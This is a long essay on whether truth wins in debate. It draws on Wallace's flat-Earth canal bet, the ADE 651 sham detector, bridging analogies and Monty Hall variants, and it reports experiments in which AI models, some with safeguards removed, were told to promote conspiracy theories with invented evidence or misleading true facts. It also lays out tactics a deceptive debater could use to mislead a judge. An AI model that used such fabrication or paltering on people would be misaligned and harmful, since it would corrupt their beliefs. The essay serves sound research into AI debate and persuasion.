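Rowbotham knew about refraction. His pamphlet quotes an encyclopaedia article that put the average effect at a seventh of the curvature but made no fixed allowance for it, because it could be less than a fifteenth or more than a fifth. Rowbotham concluded that he could ignore refraction. He added that even if he allowed for a twelfth, a figure he took from government surveyors, the flag should still have been 10 feet 8 inches out of sight. But if an effect varies too much for a fixed allowance, an experimenter has to measure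 it or find a test that depends on it less.

### Wallace raises the line of sight

In January 1870 John Hampden, a follower of Rowbotham, offered to bet £500 that nobody could show him a curved stretch of water. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who had trained as a surveyor, asked the geologist Charles Lyell for advice. Lyell thought a plain demonstration might stop "these foolish people," and Wallace accepted the bet.

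In his autobiography, Wallace describes setting up three points on the Old Bedford River, all a little over 13 feet above the water. He put his telescope on one bridge and hung a white sheet with a black band on another bridge six miles away. He put up a pole with a red disc on it halfway between them.

If the canal were flat, the disc would cover the band. If it were curved, the water in the middle would bulge above the straight line between the two ends and lift the disc. The surveyor's rule gives a bulge of 8 × 3² = 72 inches, or 6 feet. Wallace's figure was 5 feet 8 inches, and he expected refraction to reduce it to about 5 feet.

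The straight line from Wallace's telescope to the band stayed at least 7 feet above the water, while Rowbotham's line of sight had to skim the surface. Wallace's line was still subject to refraction, but it avoided the lowest air, where the temperature can change most sharply. The disc also made the test less vulnerable to refraction. A moderately strong inversion would have been enough to bring Rowbotham's flag into view, but refraction would have had to cancel the curvature completely to make Wallace's disc cover the band.

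Before the test, Wallace showed a drawing of what each theory predicted to Hampden, to Hampden's referee William Carpenter, and to John Henry Walsh, the editor of *The Field*, who later became the umpire. All three accepted it. Hampden had already written about an earlier version of the plan that "it cannot fail to be thoroughly convincing one way or the other", and Wallace quoted this back to him in *Letters to John Hampden* (1870).

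On 5 March 1870 the disc appeared well above the band. Wallace's referee certified that the water was curved, but Carpenter denied it. *The Convexity of Water* (1870), which contains the reports printed in *The Field*, records Walsh's decision that Wallace had proved a curvature of "five feet, more or less."

### How the losing side took it

Carpenter signed a sketch of the view as accurate, then objected that it proved nothing because the telescope was not level. Wallace had borrowed a surveyor's level, a telescope with a cross-hair that marks the horizontal. Through it, the disc appeared below the cross-hair, and the far marker appeared about the same distance below the disc. Carpenter said "Beautiful! Beautiful!" and jumped for joy, because he thought the equal spacing showed that the three points were in a straight line.

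In fact, the spacing should be equal on a round Earth. The disc, three miles away, should be 6 feet below the horizontal. The far marker, six miles away, should be 8 × 6² = 288 inches, or 24 feet, below it. But things look half as big from twice as far away, so 24 feet at the far bridge looks the same as 12 feet at the pole. The two markers therefore appear 6 and 12 feet below the cross-hair, evenly spaced. If they had been in a straight line with the telescope, the disc would have hidden the far marker.

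The drawing that everyone had approved apparently gave no prediction for the level, so Carpenter could decide afterwards what the view meant. Unlike some of the students Miller and colleagues tested, he observed the result correctly. He signed an accurate picture of it but explained it wrongly. Hampden refused to look through either telescope and said he trusted Carpenter.

Rowbotham, who had not been there, blamed the lenses and complained that Wallace had left out a third marker next to the telescope. He and Carpenter wanted a different test, in which an observer close to the water watches a boat move away. In *Letters to the Editor Concerning the Bedford Canal "Flat Earth" Experiment* (1870), Wallace challenged Carpenter to a test that anyone could have tried with three oranges. Carpenter was to set them in a straight line on the parapet of Waterloo Bridge, look along them from one end,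 and make the middle one appear well above the far one.

Hampden called the verdict "scandalously precipitate" in a letter in *The Bedford River Survey* (Weston-super-Mare Gazette, 1870). He spent about the next fifteen years accusing Wallace of fraud in letters, postcards and pamphlets, wrote to Wallace's wife threatening violence, and was imprisoned twice for libel. He also got his £500 back, because English law did not enforce bets and he had asked for the money before Walsh paid it out. Wallace estimated that the lawsuits cost him considerably more than he had won.

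The demonstration convinced the umpire but not the people whose prediction had failed. That may be enough for AI debate, because an honest debater only has to persuade the judge. But a judge with a strong misconception might remain unconvinced, as Carpenter did.

Wallace was also ready to make a bet he could have lost. Hampden's side had proposed placing a lamp 18 inches above the water at one bridge and looking for it from the other, and Wallace maintained that it would be invisible from 3 feet above the water. In a strong temperature inversion, it would have been visible. In 1904 Lady Elizabeth Blount, a flat-Earth campaigner, had a photographer set up his camera 2 feet above the canal, and he got a clear picture of a white sheet she had hung near the surface six miles away.

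Three years earlier, the geographer Henry Yule Oldham had repeated Wallace's experiment and got the same result. ousewashes.info's *Bedford Level Flat Earth Experiments* (2013) points out that newcomers repeated the experiment associated with what they wanted to prove. Honest debaters can hurt their own case, as Wallace nearly did, by promising a result that their theory doesn't guarantee.

### A bomb detector with nothing inside

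Rowbotham's boat really was visible, but he explained why incorrectly. The sellers of the ADE 651 offered what looked like a working bomb detector, but the person holding it produced the result.

The British company ATSC sold the device to about 20 countries. It was a swivelling antenna on a plastic handle, with no battery. The user inserted a card supposedly tuned to a particular substance, walked around to build up static electricity, and waited for the antenna to point at the target. The Iraqi government reportedly spent £52 million on these devices, and its security forces used them at hundreds of checkpoints, often instead of searching vehicles.

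The antenna did move. It hung so loosely that tiny, unconscious wrist movements could swing it. An operator who knows where the explosives are hidden will therefore tend to find them, perhaps without meaning to cheat. A sceptic who predicted that the antenna would point nowhere in particular then sees that prediction fail.

A blind test removes this effect because the operator doesn't know where the target is. In a double-blind test, nobody else present knows either, so nobody can give the operator a clue. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, tested several devices of this kind and found that none had ever beaten chance. The president of the company that made Sniffex, a similar detector, tested it at a public meeting, and it did not detect the explosives when the user didn't know where they were.

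The evidence against the ADE 651 came mostly from examining what was inside it. The US Army studied one in 2009, using X-rays among other methods, and concluded that it had no possible means of detecting explosives. A Cambridge computer scientist found that a card meant to detect TNT contained only the kind of tag shops use to prevent theft. In an informal blind test, a guard and a driver for *The New York Times* in Iraq, both licensed to carry firearms, drove two rifles and ammunition through nine checkpoints that used the device, and nobody found the weapons.

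Iraq's interior minister defended the purchase by saying the device had detected more than 16,000 bombs. A police officer who used it said most of the people he stopped were wearing perfume. In 2013 a British court sentenced Jim McCormick, who ran ATSC, to ten years in prison for fraud.

### Ways to rig a demonstration

A deceiver can choose the conditions in which the false answer looks right. Rowbotham did this with only still air and a telescope near the water. To notice the problem, his audience would have needed to know that the telescope's height matters, or to ask what happens from higher up. Someone who has never heard of refraction can still ask that. On a flat canal, three markers at equal heights should line up whether they are 1 foot above the water or 13.

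Another method is to **elicit a prediction that the true theory does not make**. Rowbotham's prediction assumed a round Earth without air, so its failure is evidence only against that combination. In the canoe puzzle, a deceptive debater could say that if the honest debater is right, putting a rock into a pool should make the water fall. The debater then drops a rock into a tank from the side, and the water rises. This doesn't contradict the honest debater's theory, because a rock that was never in the canoe was not displacing any water beforehand. The audience would have needed to hear the prediction from someone who understood and believed the theory, before the result was known. This is why Wallace got his opponents to approve his drawing. His readiness to bet on the lamp shows that a supporter can still get the prediction wrong.

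The demonstrator can also **hide a cause**. With the bomb detector, the hidden cause was the operator's knowledge of the target's location. The operator's wrist movements were so small that watching more closely would not have helped much. The audience would have needed to hide the explosives without telling the operator where they were. A dishonest canoe demonstration might use a concealed tube to add water while the debater moves the stone. The audience could ask the debater to wait just as long without moving the stone, and see whether the water still rises.

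Finally, a deceiver can **show only the runs that worked**. Suppose an operator has to say which of four boxes contains explosives and does no better than guessing. In 20 attempts, the operator will be right about 5 times. A film of those 5 successes would look impressive, since the chance of guessing correctly five times in a row is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. Every success in the film is real, so the audience can't spot the deception without knowing how many attempts there were. The minister's figure of 16,000 bombs has the same problem because it leaves out the bombs that got through.

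Rowbotham wrote that he had often repeated his canal experiments between 1838 and 1862, but his readers couldn't know whether he had left out days when the boat disappeared. His account of the original test also changed. According to ousewashes.info, he gave the flag's height above the water as 3 feet in the 1865 edition of his book and 5 feet in the 1881 edition.

All of these methods assume that the audience can see the demonstration. In a written debate, a debater can often only describe a tank, a boat and a stone, and ask the judge to believe that the water level fell. A liar can describe the opposite result just as easily, without rigging anything.

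## Can a bridging analogy lead just as smoothly to a false conclusion?

A bridging analogy needs no equipment, so a debater can use one even in an entirely written debate. The judge already accepts the starting case, so they don't need to trust the debater about that case, but they must still decide whether what was true at the start of the chain of cases is still true at the end.

### From a spring to a table

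When a book lies on a table, the table pushes up on it with a force equal to the book's weight. Many students think the table just stops the book from falling, without pushing on it. In interviews reported by Brown and Clement in 1987, 14 of 21 high school students who had never studied physics denied that the table pushes.

Clement (2013), in *Roles for Explanatory Models and Analogies in Conceptual Change*, describes a lesson that he and other researchers developed for this misconception. The teacher first asks about a hand pressing down on a spring, and most students agree that the spring pushes back. The class then considers a book on a foam pad, on a thin, flexible board, and finally on the table. The foam and the board visibly give way under the book and push back. The table does the same, but it bends too little for anyone to see. This part of the lesson takes about 25 minutes, and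 the teacher mostly asks questions.

The spring is the anchor, the table is the target, and the foam and the board are bridges. *Anchoring Student Reasoning in Prior Knowledge* (Stephens and Clement, 2008) defines an anchor as a belief that many students find self-evident, without support from an authority, and that roughly agrees with accepted physics. It also uses the word for the case that brings the belief to mind. A target is a case where students are likely to show the misconception, and each bridge shares more features with the target than the last. The spring is a strong anchor, since 93% of students answered correctly about it on a diagnostic test.

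Test scores rose by 54.5 percentage points in classes that took this unit and by 28.2 points in comparison classes. *Using bridging analogies and anchoring intuitions to deal with students' preconceptions* (Clement, 1993) reported large advantages over ordinary teaching in three areas of mechanics. STEM Learning, a British organisation that supports science teachers, still recommends the method in *Using bridging analogies to teach about balanced forces* (2024).

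The bridges don't account for all of those 26 extra points. Students also learned a microscopic model of solids and watched a beam of light bounce off a mirror on the teacher's desk and onto a wall. When someone stood on the desk, it bent, which moved the spot of light down the wall. According to Clement, some students changed their minds at each stage of the lesson.

Brown and Clement's interviews better isolate the effect of the bridges. They divided the 14 doubters into two matched groups and taught one with bridging analogies and the other with ordinary examples. The bridging group did significantly better, but with about seven students per group, the size of the advantage is uncertain. In a later study by Brown, students who read a bridging explanation also learned more than those who read a textbook passage of the same length with many examples. So the order of the cases and the links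 between them seem to matter, as well as the number of examples.

### What makes a bridge valid

Gray and Holyoak (2021) explain that an analogy depends on things having matching roles, whether or not they look alike. In their example, a cell is like a restaurant kitchen, with ribosomes as the cooks and proteins as the dishes. A learner has to understand why the kitchen works as it does and then apply that to the cell.

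A bridging analogy is valid if the feature that supports the conclusion in the anchor is also present in the target. The spring pushes back because the hand has squashed it, so the same conclusion applies to the table only if the book squashes or bends the table. The beam of light shows that it does. The table's resemblance to the flexible board is not enough to show this.

A chain can lose the important feature without any step looking suspicious. In the canoe puzzle, the honest debater's chain runs from a tiny, heavy pellet to an ordinary rock, and the pool's level falls in every case because the object sinks and pushes aside less than its own weight of water. A deceptive debater could continue through lighter and lighter rocks to pumice, a volcanic rock that floats. Pumice pushes aside its own weight of water whether it is in the canoe or floating next to it, so the level stays the same.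 The judge will miss the problem unless they ask whether the rock still sinks.

A judge who doubts the target will struggle to ask the right question, since someone who already knew that tables bend would readily believe that they push back. Kapon and diSessa (2012), in *Reasoning Through Instructional Analogies*, studied this difficulty by taking three high school students through an extended version of Clement's sequence with real objects. Two students, Sara and Jacob, came to accept that the table pushes up because it is slightly springy. The third, Adam, agreed that springs and flexible boards push back but could not believe that a solid table gives way at all.

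The interviewer then described a model in which tiny springs join the molecules of a solid. Adam understood the model and could use it to explain the upward force, but he still doubted it. He asked how the atoms in a spring "would know" to return to their original shape. This was a good objection, because the model explains solids by comparing their bonds to springs, which are solid too. Kapon and diSessa suggest that direct evidence of the table bending might have convinced him.

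Adam's case shows that someone can follow every step of a valid analogy and still reject its conclusion because of a prior belief about the target, though three students are too few to show how often this happens. A judge who relied on prior beliefs in the same way would be too quick to accept an invalid analogy whose conclusion already sounded right.

### The same hundred doors, two different answers

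In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant chooses one of three doors. One door hides a car, and two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens an unchosen door to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door. If both unchosen doors hide goats, he opens one at random.

Most people think switching makes no difference, because two doors are left and the car could be behind either. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant wrote in 1990 that the contestant should switch, thousands of readers sent her letters, including one that told her "you are the goat" (Rosenthal, 2008, *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*).

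She was right. In 300 games, the contestant's first choice will be right about 100 times and wrong about 200 times. Whenever it is wrong, the host can't reveal the car, so the car must be behind the other door he leaves closed. Switching therefore wins about 200 of the 300 games, or 2/3.

Many explanations illustrate this with 100 doors. The contestant chooses one, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens 98 of the others to reveal goats. The contestant had only a 1% chance of choosing the car, so it is almost certainly behind the other closed door. A debater can then build a valid bridging analogy by reducing the number of doors to 50, then 10, then 3. The chance of winning by switching falls from 99% to 98%, 90% and 67%, but the reason for switching stays the same because the host still avoids the car.

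Now suppose the host doesn't know where the car is. He opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal a goat. The contestant's first choice is still right in 100 of 300 games, and in those games the host always reveals a goat. In the other 200, he reveals the car half the time. That leaves 200 games in which the contestant sees a goat, and switching wins 100 of them.

With 100 doors, the contestant's first choice is right in 3 of 300 games. In the other 297, a host who opens 98 of the remaining 99 doors at random leaves the car's door closed 1 time in 99, or in 3 games. The contestant therefore sees 98 goats in only 6 games, and switching wins 3 of them.

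| 300 games | Staying wins | Switching wins | Host reveals the car | Chance that switching wins if only goats appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doors, host knows | 100 | 200 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 doors, host opens at random | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1/2 |
| 100 doors, host knows | 3 | 297 | 0 | 99/100 |
| 100 doors, host opens at random | 3 | 3 | 294 | 1/2 |

Rosenthal's general rule for problems like this is that if several possibilities start out equally likely, their probabilities after an observation are proportional to how likely the observation was under each one. Suppose the contestant chose door 1 and the host left only door 37 closed among the others. If the car is behind door 1, a host who knows where it is and a host who opens doors at random each had a 1/99 chance of leaving door 37 closed. If the car is behind door 37, the host who knows was certain to leave it closed, while the host who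 opens doors at random still had a 1/99 chance.

chance that switching wins, host knows = 1 / (1 + 1/99) = 99/100

chance that switching wins, host opens at random = (1/99) / (1/99 + 1/99) = 1/2

In both games, the contestant's first choice was probably wrong before any doors opened. But a host who opens 98 doors at random is unlikely to reveal only goats. That happens only if the contestant chose the car or the host happened to leave it behind the other closed door, and each of these had a 1 in 100 chance.

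A deceptive debater can use this picture on a judge who correctly says 1/2 for the random host. The debater says that people often assume two closed doors mean even odds, and that this is a famous mistake. The debater then asks the judge to imagine choosing one of 100 doors and watching the host open 98 others, all with goats behind them. Does the judge really think the first choice was the car? The debater has described the events on stage accurately, but they would look the same whether or not the host knew where the car was, and the correct answer depends on that.

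Honest people often leave out this difference too. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, cite 26 sources that reach the correct answer to the original problem by one of three faulty arguments. One is that the first door has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car and the host isn't allowed to open it, so opening another door reveals nothing about the first, and the last closed door must have the remaining 2/3 chance. This argument doesn't depend on the host avoiding the car, so it would also imply that switching helps when he opens doors at random, which is false.

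Fallis and Lewis note that explanations of the 100-door picture usually rely on this argument or on a stronger version, which adds that the contestant knew in advance that the host would reveal a goat. Rosenthal called the stronger version "shaky" in 2008 because it fails in slightly different games, but according to Fallis and Lewis, he used it without reservation in 2009.

Specialists also disagree about which feature matters. In Rosenthal's 50/50 version, the host slips on a banana peel and knocks open a door that happens to hide a goat. *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls* argues that this is logically equivalent to the original problem and proposes a different 50/50 version. The calculation above avoids the dispute by specifying that the host chooses at random and could have revealed the car. A judge who is new to the puzzle may not realise that this needs specifying.

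Stephens and Clement advise teachers to avoid "brittle" anchors, where a small change to the case changes people's intuition about it. The 100-door picture may have the opposite problem. People probably still want to switch when the host no longer knows where the car is, even though the chance of winning by switching drops from 99% to 50%. An anchor that stays convincing when the details change is as useful to someone who has changed a detail that affects the answer as it is to a teacher.

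### Analogies that mislead without a deceiver

Researchers could directly test whether people can detect bad analogies by giving them valid and invalid ones and comparing how often they accept each. Kapon and diSessa used only a valid sequence of analogies. The best evidence about invalid analogies comes from medical education, where students have misled themselves with them.

Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, describe eight ways in which analogies create misconceptions, with examples they found by questioning medical students. In one, many students misunderstand heart failure because they compare the heart to a single fibre of skeletal muscle. When the fibre stretches, the force it can produce rises, levels off, and then falls if the fibre stretches too far. The heart's output also rises and levels off as the heart fills with more blood.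 The students assume that further filling must make the output fall too, and conclude that hearts fail because they have stretched too far.

In a living body, the heart's output has no such falling section. Hearts fail because the process that activates the muscle breaks down, and they enlarge in response. The students had reversed cause and effect, and Spiro and colleagues found the same mistake among some physicians and in some textbooks.

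Several accurate observations made the analogy convincing. The two graphs have similar shapes up to the point where the force in the single fibre falls, the heart is made of muscle fibres, and failing hearts are enlarged. A deceptive debater could point to all three without saying anything false. But only the muscle's activation explains the failure, and the comparison with skeletal muscle hides the role of activation because skeletal muscle is always fully activated when it works.

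Spiro and colleagues' examples show that medical training doesn't reliably prevent people from accepting bad analogies. They don't report how many students made each mistake, so we can't tell how often this happens.

### How an opponent can reply

The simplest reply is to name the missing feature. An honest debater would answer the misleading 100-door picture by saying that this host doesn't know where the car is, so he didn't avoid it. This is correct but may not be enough, because Spiro and colleagues found that students tended to remember an analogy and forget warnings about its limits, even when teachers and textbooks stated those warnings clearly.

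People may remember how an analogy differs from the real thing and still be misled by it. Medical students often learn about blood flow by comparing blood vessels to household pipes. They know that vessels stretch and pipes don't, but they still misunderstand how stretching affects the flow, because they try to explain everything by the width of the pipe. An honest debater should therefore point out the missing feature and explain how it changes the answer. A warning from an opponent may also be more effective than one from the teacher who chose the analogy, but Spiro and colleagues did not study debates.

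A deceptive debater can copy this reply because every analogy leaves something out. Gray and Holyoak point out that restaurant kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two, as cells do, but this doesn't make the comparison between cooks and ribosomes wrong. A deceptive debater could object to a valid use of the 100-door picture by saying that the real game has only three doors. This is true and sounds important, but the number of doors affects only how much switching helps. The deceiver could also invent a difference by claiming that springs bend and solid tables do not, which Adam already believed.

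An opponent can also offer a rival analogy, which Spiro and colleagues recommend because a second vivid picture can compete with the first in a way that a warning cannot. For the random host, the opponent could describe two contestants who each choose a different door at random out of 100. Someone opens the other 98, and all of them hide goats. Neither contestant has any reason to want the other's door. A host who leaves one door closed at random is in the same position as the second contestant, so this analogy correctly gives a 1/2 chance of winning by switching.

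But this analogy can be applied to the wrong case just as easily as the original. If the host does know where the car is, a deceptive debater can compare the last closed door to a second contestant's random choice and talk the judge out of switching. The judge then has two clear analogies that give opposite answers and still has to work out which one fits.

Some analogies make the important feature easier to see. *Josh Miller's alternative, more intuitive, formulation of Monty Hall problem* (2019) replaces the doors with three boxers. One of them always beats the other two, who are equally matched. You guess that Boxer 1 is the best, and then Boxer 2 beats Boxer 3. Boxer 2 now has a 2/3 chance of being the best, because he has passed a test that Boxer 1 hasn't taken. If the host opens a door at random, the matching story has no fight. Someone sends Boxer 3 home, and he turns out not to be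 the best. A deceiver who used the boxing story for a random host would have to include a fight that has no counterpart in the game, and the opponent could challenge that specific detail. The judge still has to understand the comparison, though, and the post describes its writer's initial confusion because nobody in the boxing story seemed to play the host.

The third possible reply is to run a simulation, one kind of verifiable demonstration. Vos Savant asked mathematics classes to play the original game with paper cups and pennies, and they reported that she was right. Simulations are harder for a deceiver to use because the judge can watch the count or repeat the simulation at home. However, the result depends on the rules. For example, if the host opens doors at random, someone has to decide what to do with the rounds in which he reveals the car.

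| What happens when a random host reveals the car | Games counted out of 300 | Switching wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the game | 200 | 100, or 1/2 |
| Count the game as a loss | 300 | 100, or 1/3 |
| Close the door and open the other one instead | 300 | 200, or 2/3 |

Only the first rule answers the contestant's question, because the contestant has already seen a goat. Under the last rule, the host always ends up showing a goat, just as if he knew where the car was, even though the rule sounds like a harmless way to avoid wasting a game. A deceptive debater could use it to get 2/3 without faking any results.

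Fallis and Lewis warn that even an honest simulation of the original game can measure the wrong probability. Suppose that the contestant chooses door 1 and the host knows where the car is but finds door 2 hard to open, so he opens it only when the car is behind door 3. Over 300 games, switching wins 200. But the host opens door 3 in 200 of those games, and switching wins only 100 of them. A contestant who sees door 3 open therefore has an even chance of winning by switching, although the overall total suggests 2/3.

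The judge has to check a simulation's rules against the original question to catch a rigged one. This is still easier than judging a whole analogy, because the rules are short and the opponent can point to the exact line that is wrong. Both debaters could also agree on the rules before anyone uses the simulation, as Wallace and his opponents did when they approved his drawing.

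## Are AI systems as persuasive when they talk people into errors as when they talk them out?

Classroom trials rarely teach the same lesson with both true and false content, but researchers can easily make this comparison with an AI system. They can randomly assign a language model to argue for or against a claim and keep everything else the same.

Early work tested only whether AI could talk people out of errors. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true.

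In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's study, about 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy theory that was true, such as the CIA's MK Ultra mind-control experiments. The AI still had instructions to talk them out of this true belief. Their belief didn't clearly change, but only about two dozen people were in this group, and the AI may have admitted that they were right. The researchers left open whether AI persuasion works equally well for true and false content.

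### The same conspiracy theory, argued both ways

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied that question in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The numbers below come from the July 2026 revision. An earlier version covered only the first three experiments, with 2,724 people, and some of its figures were slightly different. For example, the average rise in belief in the first experiment was 13.7 points in the earlier version and 13.6 in the revision.

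Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. An AI summarised the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 went on to discuss the theory with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. They then rated the theory again. The AI was allowed to invent evidence whichever side it was on. A typical conversation in the first experiment took about five minutes.

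An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The AI arguing against a theory was therefore nearly always in the position of an honest debater, and the AI arguing for it was in the position of a deceptive one.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed by further training. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. Measured in points of belief instead of success rates, the truth advantage was 12.1 − 13.6 = −1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

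The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards, which made little difference. The AI tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and raised belief by 11.9 points. Debunking lowered belief by 12.9 points. The truth advantage was 1.0 point, with a similar margin of error. Any average benefit from honesty in these conversations was probably less than 4 points.

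One participant in this experiment initially thought there was a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence, and the participant's rating rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation that corrected the false claims.

### Large changes, ratings and corrections

In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far and produced more small changes. The averages don't show this difference. Large changes were also more common after debunking in the later experiments.

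This may be a real advantage for the truth, but participants' starting points could explain part of it. The average participant began at 55. Rising by 40 points requires starting at 60 or below, while falling by 40 requires starting at 40 or above, so more people probably had room for a large fall. Large changes also matter less when a judge is undecided. A judge at 55 who has to pick one of two answers will switch whether they fall by 6 points or 40.

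Participants in the first two experiments also rated the misleading AI more favourably than the debunking AI. In the first, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI. They also said it gave them more new information and was more collaborative, but saw no clear difference in bias. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because the debunking AI had to challenge theories people found partly credible, while the promoting AI agreed with them. However, when they pooled conversations from all four experiments, the debunking AI scored higher on a combined rating. The abstract reports only the ratings that favoured the misleading AI, so these ratings deserve less weight than the changes in belief.

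After an AI had promoted a theory, the researchers corrected it. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. So the false beliefs were not hard to undo, at least straight away.

But the correction had advantages that an honest debater wouldn't have. Participants first read that the AI might have used false information, and had to confirm that they understood this. A new AI, which could see the full transcript and the first AI's instructions, then went through the false claims one by one. A judge in a debate gets no such warning from a neutral party, and hears both sides accuse each other of making false claims.

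The fourth experiment also gave a corrective conversation to people who had talked to a debunking AI, and the effect of the debunking persisted. This suggests that corrections don't just undo the effect of any earlier conversation. None of the experiments tested what happens when an AI falsely tells people that an honest conversation was full of lies.

### Telling the AI to use only the truth

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues withdrew GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and told it that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments." The table compares the first three experiments. In it, a false claim is one that supported the AI's side and scored below 40 out of 100 in an automated fact-check.

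| | Rise in belief after promotion | Fall in belief after debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, truth only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The debunking AI lost about 2 points under the rule, which could easily be chance, and the promoting AI lost about 7. The truth advantage therefore rose by 5.4 points, from 1.0 to 6.4.

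The researchers recruited the two groups separately, and people in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average, so the comparison is less secure than one within a single experiment. They also treat all of the third experiment's results as exploratory because they didn't register its plan separately.

The AI became less effective at promoting conspiracy theories for two reasons. In 14.8% of the conversations, it didn't argue for the theory at all. It often began to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. In the other 85.2%, the AI did argue for the theory, but it had only 64% of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had without the rule, or about 7.6 points. Putting the two together gives roughly the result in the table:

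0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points

If the AI had always argued for the theory but with these weaker arguments, the rise would have been 7.6 points instead of 11.9. Weaker arguments therefore account for about 4 of the 7 lost points, and refusals for about 3. The split depends on which cause is counted first, but it is close to even. The paper's discussion attributes the drop largely to refusals, which seems to understate how much the weaker arguments contributed.

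Only the weaker arguments matter for debate, because a debater trained to win would have no reason to concede by changing sides. To estimate the difference that remains without such concessions, Costello and colleagues left out the theories that the AI wouldn't promote. They compared the conversations in which it argued for a theory with debunking conversations in which it would have been willing to argue for the theory. Debunking was still 3.1 points more effective, but the uncertainty range runs from almost nothing to about 6 points.

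The rule also worked only if the AI followed it. A deceptive debater could ignore an instruction to be accurate, and the advantage would then disappear unless someone caught the false statements.

### Misleading people with accurate facts

Even with the rule, the promoting AI raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. Few of its claims were false, so it mostly relied on paltering, which is using accurate statements to create a false impression. The AI can stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side so that they seem connected.

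The deceptive debater in the canoe puzzle could do the same. The debater could truthfully say that the rock, which was not in the water before, now takes up 10 litres at the bottom of the pool, and that the water that used to be there has to go somewhere. This argument leaves out only that the canoe floats higher without its 25-kilogram load, and so displaces 25 litres less than before.

This method seems to have been important even when the AI was free to lie. Among the conversations in which the AI promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter with the most accurate claims. In the first two experiments, these raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, not much less than the averages of 13.6 and 11.9. However, these conversations weren't a random sample, and the AI may have lied less about theories with more real evidence behind them.

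Research on political persuasion also suggests that lies add little persuasive power. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. AIs that made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion did not clearly change.

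That was a weak test, because the instruction produced so few extra falsehoods. Political opinions also usually have real facts on both sides, so an AI can argue for either without inventing any. Far fewer accurate facts support the idea that the Moon landings were faked, which may be why a ban on false claims made more difference when the topic was a conspiracy theory.

Training an AI on human ratings may make its use of selective truth more harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how much four misleading tactics by an AI shopping assistant harmed users' decisions. Before this training, paltering (misleading people with selective true statements) did about as much harm as unverified claims. Afterwards, the estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, and it became the most harmful of the four.

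Misleading arguments made from true statements are a bigger problem for an honest debater than ordinary lies. The honest debater can answer a lie by disproving a specific sentence, but answering a misleading argument whose statements are all true requires supplying the missing fact and explaining why it changes the answer. In the canoe puzzle, that means teaching the judge how floating works.

### Stronger models and public posts

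The fourth experiment used four of the leading models at the time, again allowing them to invent evidence but leaving their developers' safeguards in place. Three of the models usually promoted the theory when told to.

| Model | Rise in belief after promotion | Fall in belief after debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
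| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

These models shifted people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had, both when arguing for conspiracy theories and when arguing against them. The truth advantage ranged from −6.1 points for Claude to 9.2 for Gemini and averaged close to zero across the three models, so there is no sign here that it grows as models become more persuasive. Claude was the best of the three at promoting conspiracy theories and also made the fewest false claims, but three models are too few to show a pattern.

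The fourth model, GPT-5.2, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and more often argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in these conversations. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly refuses to mislead people in this way, but not that people are any better at spotting a model that will mislead them.

Participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking had a clear advantage over promotion on this measure. After debunking, the share of people who would publicly support the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22. After promotion by Claude or Grok, public support rose by only about 9 points, which could have been due to chance. Promotion by Gemini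 produced no clear change.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, a judge who has to defend a verdict in public might be harder to mislead than one who gives it in private. Nobody has tested this in a debate, and the study's participants knew their posts would not go online.

### Paid persuaders in a quiz

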